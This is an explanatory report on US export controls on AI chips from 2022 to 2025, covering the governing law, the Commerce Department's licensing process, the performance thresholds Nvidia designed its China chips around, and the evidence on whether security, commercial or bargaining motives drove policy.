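# Commercial and national-security motives in US AI chip export policy, 2022 to 2025

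## Who controls AI chip exports, and how motives can be told apart

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the advanced processors used to build and run large AI models. The government cited national security, and the main target was China. In 2025 the policy shifted several times. The government dropped a worldwide licensing rule, backed large chip sales to the Gulf states, and let sales to China resume in return for a share of the revenue. Officials said the loosening, like the original restrictions, was good for national security. Critics suspected it had more to do with company profits, trade talks or the government's own income. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know who makes the decisions, under what law, and what would count as evidence of a motive.

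An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and serving the finished model to users takes many more. A country's stock of chips therefore limits how capable its models can be and how many copies it can run. Governments care because the chips that run a shopping assistant can also run software that sorts intelligence, finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks or simulates weapons. Export lawyers call an item with both civilian and military uses "dual-use".

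Very few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and developers have written much of their software for its hardware. AMD, also American, is its main rival among companies that sell such chips to others. Neither owns a chip factory, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading designs. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands can build the most advanced ones. Mastering any of these steps took decades and enormous sums, and China's own chip industry is still trying to catch up. This concentration gives Washington unusual leverage, because it can regulate the American designers directly and many foreign suppliers through the American technology in their products. It also means that a single licensing decision can raise or lower one company's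 sales by billions of dollars.

### The Export Control Reform Act

The controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lists the purposes for which the president is to control exports (U.S. Code, *Export Control Reform*, 2019). Most concern weapons and war: preventing the use of goods in weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, attacks on critical infrastructure and threatening military programmes, and preserving the "qualitative military superiority of the United States". The list also covers the defence industrial base and foreign policy, including human rights.

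Congress put economic conditions in the same passage. The government may use export controls only "after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary. It must keep evaluating how the controls affect American competitiveness. Congress also warned that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective for goods that buyers can easily get elsewhere.

In another provision of the Act, Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and that such leadership requires American firms to compete in world markets. On that view, a lost sale may slightly weaken national security as well as hurt business. An official can therefore cite the Act in good faith either to refuse a chip sale or to approve one, which makes motives harder to tell apart.

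Congress left the rest largely to the executive. The Act names no chips and sets no performance limits. The Secretary of Commerce, consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, decides what goes on the control list, what conditions a licence carries and which exceptions apply. The Secretary can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. Congress exempted the system from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which ordinarily requires agencies to publish draft rules, take public comments and defend the final rules in court if challenged. The executive must still notify one committee in each chamber before amending the regulations and explain the reasons for the change.

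Officials can use this freedom to loosen or tighten controls. In January 2026 they used it to loosen the rules on chips for China. They used it again that November for a 132-page rule on overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that this rule also introduced new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. One of the few firm limits in the Act is a ban on charging fees for licence applications, which became awkward once chipmakers began to owe the government a share of their China sales.

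### A licensing bureau inside a trade department

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and issues licences to ship controlled items to specific buyers. The department's International Trade Administration helps American companies sell abroad, so the Secretary of Commerce is responsible for both promoting and restricting exports. Since 2026, these two jobs have overlapped on AI. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to assemble packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government would promote the chosen packages and could give their licence applications priority, though it promised no approvals. Companies submitted 78 applications to the program, according to the International Trade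 Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

Members of Congress have complained about this arrangement for years. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), its Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, concluded that BIS too often put business ahead of national security and routinely ignored the security agencies. He was still pressing for reform in April 2026, with his own party in the White House, which suggests that his criticism of BIS under a Democratic administration was not only partisan. In *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026), published by his office, he argued that BIS's private letters to companies bypassed the Pentagon and the State Department, and that only industry representatives had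 sat on its technical advisory boards. The US-China Commission, which advises Congress, went further and proposed combining BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office in a single agency, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also have a formal role in licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the steps and deadlines. BIS has nine days after registering an application to approve it, return it, give notice that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other agencies. Defense (called the Department of War in the administration's recent documents) looks mainly at national security and regional stability. State covers those areas plus human rights-related controls, terrorism and sanctions, and Energy looks mainly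 at nuclear proliferation. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial with reasons. If it doesn't respond in time, BIS treats that as consent.

If the departments disagree, the case goes to the chair of an Operating Committee, a Commerce official who decides alone. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of senior officials and then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, both of which decide by vote. The last appeal is to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time BIS spends negotiating conditions or checking the buyer.

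Nvidia's H200, a chip much more powerful than those it had designed for China, went through this process. The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China* reported that Commerce had sent the applications to State, Energy and Defense. Its later article, *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, cited a Financial Times report that Commerce had finished its analysis while State was still pushing for tougher restrictions. Reuters could not immediately confirm the account. If it is right, the two departments disagreed about what was safe to allow, even though they were considering the same chips and buyers.

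Outsiders rarely see such disputes. A former Operating Committee chair, writing for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, explains that even the applicant, who learns the decision, isn't told the details of each agency's objections. The Act keeps licence records confidential, with exceptions for Congress, which is how the public learned in November 2026 that BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000 AI chips for China over about six months. The records, described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they show what officials were willing to permit but don't establish how many chips China received.

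Reviewers judge an application by the standard BIS has set for that item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In a case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the use and the safeguards without presuming an outcome. It is unclear how strong a case an applicant needs to overcome the presumption of denial, and in its 2023 recommendations the House committee asked BIS to spell this out.

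Still, the choice of standard changes what companies do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. Among other conditions, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and it can ship no more than half as many units to China and Macau as to customers in the United States.

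### Five aims, and the difference between security and safety

A decision about chip exports can have at least five motives. The security motive is to deny a rival state military or strategic capability. The safety motive is to keep the most capable AI where someone can govern misuse and accidents. The commercial motive is to protect the sales, profits or market share of American firms, and the revenue motive is to raise money for the government itself. The bargaining motive is to use access to chips to win concessions in another negotiation, such as one over tariffs or minerals.

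These aims have very unequal standing in the Act. Security is a concern throughout, and officials must also weigh commerce. Bargaining could fall under the broad term "foreign policy". The Act covers safety only in part, because Congress listed weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure but not accidents with civilian technology. Raising revenue is not one of the Act's purposes.

Military security and AI safety are easily confused as motives because either can be a reason to refuse China a chip. The military argument is about who holds the capability. Someone concerned only with that would accept an American laboratory carelessly training a dangerous model, provided China did not get it first, while someone concerned with safety would object. Conversely, a batch of chips might help a rival's navy process sonar data but be far too small to train a leading model, which is a military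 concern and hardly a safety one.

Reporting often blurs the motives behind export rules. Johnson linked the November 2026 rule to growing concern about AI in hacking and bioweapon design, but the passage he quoted from the rule is about stopping companies headquartered in "countries of concern" from training advanced models.

One argument for keeping frontier computing power in a few allied states is that hardware is easier to monitor than software, which is easily copied, or researchers, who move between countries. A leading model needs a large installation that uses a lot of electricity and is full of hardware from a handful of suppliers, so an inspector can find it and count what is inside. If most of that hardware is in a few states that trust one another, their governments can agree on common rules, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting finished models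 against theft, reporting accidents, and perhaps pausing development if something goes badly wrong. Each additional state with its own frontier installations makes such an agreement harder to reach and puts more competitive pressure on every developer to hurry. The argument depends on the favoured states making those rules, since otherwise concentration only determines who takes the risks. It also weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and the rest of the world would have to accept a few states holding a good deal of power.

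### Inferring a motive from an act

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so the evidence has to come from what officials do. An act helps tell motives apart only if people with different motives would judge it differently.

In a hypothetical case, an American company applies to ship 30,000 AI chips to a data-centre operator in a friendly country. The operator rents out computing power over the internet, and some of its customers are Chinese firms. These firms would get remote access, meaning they could use chips in another country without importing them. BIS approves the sale on condition that the operator refuses service to the Chinese firms. An official who cared only about security could approve the sale on these terms, and so could one who cared only about sales, so the approval gives almost no evidence of the motive.

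Then the operator complains that it cannot fill the building without its Chinese tenants and threatens to cancel half the order. BIS drops the condition. The official who cares about sales would do this readily, while the one who cares about security would normally let the order shrink. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an observer starts out thinking the two officials equally likely, and expects the commercial one to grant the original conditional licence nine times in ten and the security one eight times in ten. Seeing the licence granted moves the odds only to 9 to 8 in favour of the commercial official. If the commercial official would drop the condition seven times in ten and the security official once in ten, seeing it dropped moves even odds to 7 to 1.

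Other outcomes would suggest other motives. A flat refusal would be evidence against a commercial motive, but it would not show whether the concern was security or safety. Requiring every tenant, including American ones, to test large models for dangerous abilities would be a stronger sign of a safety motive, because an official worried only about China would have no reason to burden American tenants. If BIS approved the sale in return for a tenth of the price, that would suggest a revenue motive, because the buyer and the risks would be the same as before and only the government's income would change. If BIS left the application untouched until the host country cut its tariff on American beef, then approved it with no new safeguards, bargaining would be the natural explanation.

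All this assumes that the observer knows what the official believes about the effects of a sale. Some officials hold the dependence argument, that selling US chips abroad protects security by keeping foreign developers on American technology, and they might let the Chinese tenants stay for security reasons. An observer using the test can therefore mistake a disagreement about facts for a difference in aims. To guard against this, the observer can check whether the official applies the same belief when no large sale depends on it.

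Motives are also hard to tell apart because most officials want both security and sales. It is then more useful to ask which motive was decisive, meaning that officials would have acted differently without it. Sometimes either motive alone would have led to the same decision. A licence can also be a compromise between departments with different aims, in which case there may be no single motive behind it.

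When officials cite national security as the reason for a decision, their statements are poor evidence of whether that was their motive. BIS described its January 2026 loosening as "necessary to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, and exempted it from an executive order on cutting regulation on the ground that its main direct benefit was to national security. The officials may have believed this, but under the Act they needed a reason of that kind whether or not they did. An official who volunteers that a decision was about money or a trade deal provides better evidence, because the admission brings no legal advantage.

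Timing is weak evidence too. Occasionally the government confirms a link between two events. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), for example, presents the January rule as following President Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025. More often the only evidence is the order of events, such as a chief executive's visit to the White House followed a week later by a favourable decision. The visit may have changed the president's mind, or the decision may already have been coming and the executive had heard about it. Without drafts or testimony from before the visit, the dates alone cannot settle which.

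## How chip limits were set and how Nvidia designed chips to fit them, 2022 to 2024

Nvidia received its first numerical limits in a private letter. On 26 August 2022 the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to ship two chips to China or Russia: the A100, then a standard processor for training large models, and its forthcoming successor, the H100. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips, according to the company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The government's stated reason was the risk of military use. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* put the sales affected that quarter at $400 million. The law firm newsletter Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade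 Matters* (2022) noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely used such letters, but they allowed it to act immediately.

Three weeks later President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the wider policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He rejected the old "sliding scale", under which the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". On a sliding scale, officials raise the limits as technology advances, so China can always buy chips a few years behind the best. If the limits stay fixed, the gap grows with each new generation. Sullivan also promised industry a chance to give its views "at the right time".

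### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the letter's two tests into a general rule on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited a human rights concern, the use of AI to track and monitor citizens. BIS justified restricting the whole country instead of a list of buyers by arguing that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to the armed forces, made it hard to tell military buyers from civilian ones.

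Under the rule, an exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could transfer data to and from other chips, not counting memory chips, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored 4,800 or more for processing speed. BIS later named this score total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips typically do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different lengths comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. Officials would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

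BIS had in effect set its limits on processing performance and link speed at the level of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's published figures for the A100 give 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), which is 4% above the limit. The chip's link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 15,832, and its link runs at 900 gigabytes per second.

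The rationale for the link test was that chips training a large model must constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave the processors waiting. The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so exporters could still sell fast chips with slower links. BIS apparently assumed these would be much less useful for training.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia fit its chips to the limits by keeping the processors fast and slowing the links between chips. By early November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 whose link ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, as Euronews (2022) reported from Reuters. The company said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter and met the government's "clear test". Nvidia had known the outline of that test since the August letter, which helps explain how it produced the chip so quickly. It also stressed that nobody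 could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit, which mattered because BIS had covered chips "programmable to have" the higher rate. Neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department would say whether they had discussed the design beforehand.

The H800 followed in March 2023. It was an H100 modified in the same way, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia cut its link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The H800 kept the H100's processing speed, so a chip with more than three times the TPP limit was legal to sell in China.

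DeepSeek's later work showed how far good engineering could make up for the slower link. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported training a leading model on 2,048 H800s. They used a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each piece of text. They also designed the model so that one batch of work could send data while another was computing. This is a developer's account of its own success, and the team might have done better with H100s. Even so, it is strong evidence against the idea that slower links would keep such chips from training advanced models.

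### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar conclusion before DeepSeek published its results. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Fortune (2023) described the revision of the limits as an attempt to stop the trade in Nvidia's tweaked and relabelled chips.

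The new limits did not include a test of link speed. (In reply to one public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the test, but the limits contain only measures of processing speed and density.) Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links, which stopped unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

BIS also added a limit on performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could have replaced one H100 with four chips a quarter of the size, and a buyer could have used the four together. Each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, under the 4,800 limit, but the same performance density as the H100, about 19. BIS set the highest density limit at 5.92, close to the density of a chip the size of the H100 with a TPP of 4,800.

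The two measures define two tiers. A chip falls in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It falls in the lower tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. To sell an upper-tier data-centre chip to China, an exporter needed a licence that BIS would presumptively deny. For a lower-tier chip, the exporter could notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether officials objected. BIS exempted chips made for other uses, such as gaming, if their TPP was below 4,800, and allowed the same notification process for those at or above that level.

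The following table applies both sets of limits to Nvidia's chips. The speeds and areas are those Nvidia published, except that the H20, the chip Nvidia designed next, is assumed to have the same area as the H100.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes, upper tier |
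| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No, link too slow | Yes, upper tier |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes, upper tier |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No, link too slow | Yes, upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No, TPP too low | No, below both tiers |

The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. The other route into that tier requires a density of 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9. If the chip had been 2% faster, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS and give officials a chance to object. Nvidia almost certainly designed the H20 to stay just below the threshold.

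The density test made this approach possible because it catches small, efficient chips but passes a large chip with much of its computing capacity disabled, which has a low density. Because BIS had dropped the link test, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced on the H800.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

BIS limited how fast a chip could calculate, but neither of its rules limited how fast the chip could read its own memory. Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. According to manufacturer's figures collected in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% as many as the H100.

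Whether computing speed or memory speed matters more depends on the task. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, but it does little arithmetic with each parameter. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of roughly one or two operations per byte read when a chip serves a single user. The H20 can do about 74 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and the H100 about 590. Both have far more computing speed than this task needs, so the chip with faster memory generates text faster.

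The H20 can read all the parameters of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters in 17.5 milliseconds, which limits it to 57 tokens per second. The H100 takes 20.9 milliseconds, which limits it to 48. The H20 needs only about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token, so its slow processor hardly affects how fast it generates tokens.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for the whole group but must do more arithmetic for each added user. In this simplified example, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users and the H100's at about 295. With 100 users, the H100 could produce more than twice as many tokens as the H20. Real services fall between these cases, because the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation. Liu calculated that a DeepSeek-style model answering 64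 requests together needs about 11 operations per byte read, well below the 74 the H20 can perform. Tests on a working H20 cluster reached 81% of the advertised memory speed and 89% of the advertised 8-bit computing speed, so the manufacturer's figures are a fair guide.

Training, by contrast, is usually limited by computing speed, because the chip processes large blocks of text at once and reuses each parameter many times after reading it. On paper, a developer needs almost seven H20s to match the computing speed of one H100, plus the extra electricity and networking to run them. The H20 has the same weakness when processing a long prompt before generating an answer.

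When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, it was mainly concerned with training, and it described the new limits as a way "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled." Running models became more important as developers built reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that these models depend on generating text quickly.

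### Why the limits left gaps

BIS's own account gives some support to the idea that it deliberately balanced security against sales. In the 2023 rule, BIS described the original controls as a "calibrated approach" meant to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or unduly interfering with trade. The lower tier and the gaming exemption fit that description. BIS also told commenters that it preferred complex, focused controls to simple, broad ones because it wanted civilian trade with China to continue.

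However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more likely allowed sales of the H800 because it overestimated how much a slower link between chips would hurt training than because it was balancing commercial and security interests. Officials who had knowingly accepted the sales as a compromise would have had little reason to discover a year later that such chips were nearly as good for training. Balancing also does not fit Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, which BIS said the 2022 controls had followed. The revision also reduced Nvidia's sales, so protecting them cannot have been the decisive motive for that step.

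Officials' choice of procedure, as well as their workload, helps explain why the mistake lasted so long. The Economist's *Why America's controls on sales of AI tech to China* noted that the Commerce Department took a year to close off Nvidia's first workaround. During that year, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was short of money and staff and had to deal with 43 sets of comments on 78 topics. But BIS could legally have issued a rule without public comment, and in August 2022 it had restricted Nvidia's chips overnight by letter.

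Industry could influence the limits through BIS's technical advisory committees. BIS consulted the committees before the 2022 rule and "engaged extensively" with them over the revised limits. One committee worked closely with officials on how exporters should calculate TPP. Consulting them was a sensible way to write a workable rule, because companies know things about chips that the government doesn't, but it also let interested parties help shape the details. Some of the committees' discussions were closed to the public, and the published record doesn't show who proposed 2,400 or why. After these consultations, BIS made the controls broader, although many commenters had asked for narrower ones.

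BIS is less likely to have been surprised by the H20, because by October 2023 it had already seen Nvidia design two chips around a published limit. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo complained about this practice on 2 December. *We cannot let China get these chips* (Martin, 2023) reported her warning that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She acknowledged that the controls had cost chip companies revenue but said that national security mattered more. She also asked Congress for more money for BIS, whose budget she put at $200 million.

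A longer account of the same appearance, Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*, shows that she saw the method itself as the problem. "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line," she said. She wanted continuous talks in which the government would make its intentions clear and companies would keep any "AI special sauce" out of their chips for China. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidance". With a numerical limit, every exporter knows what is legal and competitors are treated alike, but designers also know exactly how far to scale back a chip. A general ban on chips useful for AI would be harder to evade, but exporters could not know in advance what it covered, and officials would have more room to favour one company over another.

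Raimondo did not carry out her threat against the H20. Fierce Sensors had named the chip in its report on her speech, so BIS almost certainly knew about it, and it could have sent Nvidia another letter. The H20 was still outside the limits when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration first required a licence for it that April. By 2024 officials knew about this gap and left it open, possibly because they considered it acceptable to sell a chip so weak at training, or because they disagreed among themselves.

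### Military reasons and AI safety

AI safety, as distinct from military security, is almost absent from these documents. In the 2022 rule, BIS discussed AI as a tool for weapons, intelligence and surveillance. It objected to surveillance on human rights grounds, so its stated reasons were not purely military, but this objection was still about what the Chinese government would do with working AI systems. Sullivan made no safety argument in his speech either, and spoke of leadership, military strength and the theft or abuse of American technology.

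In 2023 BIS came slightly closer to a safety argument when it expressed concern about "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" (foundation models are general-purpose ones). But the dangers it listed were better weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, missile guidance and cyber attacks, all in the context of China's military ambitions. A member of the public came closest to a safety argument, writing that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world, to which BIS's full reply was "BIS agrees."

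The rule's design matches its stated reasons. BIS extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including the Gulf states, but said it would generally approve sales there unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The new limits did not depend on whether a buyer took safety measures with its models. President Biden addressed safety testing separately, in an executive order he signed within two weeks of the rule's release. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

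## How Nvidia lobbied, and what its influence can be shown to be

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence. It had a growing business there to protect. The company's annual reports give these sales to customers in China, including Hong Kong:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Sales in China ($ billion) | Total sales ($ billion) | China's share |
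|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 26% |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 21% |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 60.9 | 17% |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 130.5 | 13% |

The figures include gaming chips and other products as well as AI chips. Nvidia sorted sales by the customer's billing address, so the figures leave out any chips that a Chinese company bought through an office in, say, Singapore.

Nvidia's sales in China almost tripled in the two years after the first controls, but China's share of its total sales fell because sales elsewhere grew even faster. Nvidia's total sales would still have grown by 86% in the second year if it had sold nothing in China that year. The company had a lot of money at stake in China but didn't depend on the Chinese market to survive.

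The cost of losing the market became clearer in April 2025, when the government required a licence for the H20. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use, and later recorded $4.5 billion. It also estimated that it had missed $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and would miss about $8 billion in the next. Huang put the cost at $15 billion, according to Quartz's *Jensen Huang walked into the White House*. By December 2026 he was telling Congress that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang had a strong incentive to give a high figure, and this one is nearly six times Nvidia's sales in China in the best year in the table.

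Most American suppliers hit by export controls have fared worse than Nvidia. Economists led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its restricted lists. The suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million in market value and about $130 billion in all. The suppliers also lost revenue and bank credit, and the economists found little sign that they had replaced the lost customers elsewhere. Nvidia did replace its lost customers, because developers around the world wanted more AI chips than it could supply.

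### Paid lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report each quarter what they spent, which bills and issues they raised and which agencies they contacted. They don't have to disclose what they asked for. Nvidia reported spending about $640,000 in 2024. Meta reported more than $24 million that year, and the AI developer Anthropic, a far smaller company that wants tighter chip controls, reported about $720,000. Nvidia added to its Washington staff in 2025 and spent several times as much as before, though still far less than Meta.

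These totals are a poor measure of Nvidia's effort because they hardly reflect the work of its chief executive, who is its most important advocate. The law treats someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client over a quarter, so a chief executive who talks to the president every couple of months doesn't have to register.

The totals also leave out gifts. Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, about 39 times its reported lobbying spending for 2024. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang testified the White House had asked for the money. He said he didn't know who had made the request, but that it wasn't Trump and, to his knowledge, wasn't Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. About a month after the donation, the administration decided to allow sales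 of the H200 to China. When a congressman pressed him on the timing, Huang said the donation and the decision were unrelated, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026).

A company awaiting a government decision will find it hard to refuse such a request, and that is troubling whether or not the money changed anything. But the gift is weak evidence that Nvidia bought the decision, because Amazon and Microsoft also gave to the ballroom, and both backed a bill that would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones.

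### The public argument

Huang made his case in interviews, at conferences and at think tanks, usually relying on the dependence argument. "Depriving someone of technology is not a goal, it's a tactic," he told CNN in mid-2025, as quoted by Quartz. He said that restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips, and that American leadership depended on developers everywhere, including Chinese ones, building on American products.

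Huang's argument changed with the product, but each version supported selling whatever Nvidia most wanted to sell next. In July 2025 he was asking to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened for China. By December he was telling reporters that Nvidia could not "degrade" its chips for China because buyers there "won't accept that", and that it should offer the most competitive chips it could (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). A year later he told House investigators that selling China chips from the more advanced Blackwell generation would be good for America. Circumstances had changed in between, since Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying the H20.

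Huang's testimony also weakened his public case in two ways. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", meaning the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries not allowed to have them. Under oath he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. The summary also records that he was unfamiliar with military uses of his chips and would defer to the government on them. The security case for selling depends on how China's armed forces use the chips as well as on how Chinese developers choose their hardware. An executive can know a great deal about those developers' choices and still know little about military use.

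The administration came to make much the same argument as Huang, and Quartz concluded that his version "appears to have landed". It is hard to tell who persuaded whom, because David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already arguing in public for spreading American technology abroad, and officials who had decided to allow sales for other reasons would have found Huang's argument convenient to repeat.

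### Huang's meetings and what followed them

On Friday 4 April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where seats cost $1 million each. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, cited two anonymous sources who knew of the government's plans. The sources said officials had been working for months on controls for the H20 and were ready to impose them as soon as the following week, but the White House put the plan on hold after the dinner. One of them said this followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in AI data centres in the United States.

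The story appeared on 9 April. According to Nvidia's later filing, the government told the company that same day that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Also on 14 April, Nvidia announced that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion worth of AI hardware in the United States over four years. (The figure is the value of the planned output, which is a good deal easier to promise than the same sum in new investment.)

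At least three explanations fit these events. Trump may have granted a reprieve and then changed his mind, officials who wanted the ban may have overturned the reprieve within days, or the sources may have mistaken a delay for a reversal. The last explanation has some support, since a third source told Feng and Allyn that staff shortages at BIS had slowed the controls. Feng and Allyn could not establish whether Huang spoke to Trump at the dinner. Whichever explanation is right, Nvidia had access to the president's club and a very large pledge to offer, and within ten days it had lost the sales it was trying to protect.

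Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July and, by press accounts, made his case to both the president and Lutnick. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Quartz noted that the decision also fitted the trade talks with China, in which Beijing had been demanding access to AI chips. The administration therefore also had a bargaining motive for the decision, and it is not possible to tell from the July meeting which motive was decisive.

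Huang discussed export controls with Trump in person on 3 December, then had a closed meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The same day, he also appeared publicly at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for an event published as CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. However, news agencies had reported in late November that officials were already considering H200 sales, so Huang did not introduce the idea that week.

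The senators probably did not influence that decision. They had no vote on it, and their reactions varied. Brown quoted Mike Rounds of South Dakota calling the discussion "very healthy", while John Kennedy of Louisiana stayed away because he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source". The meeting probably mattered more for the legislation then before Congress.

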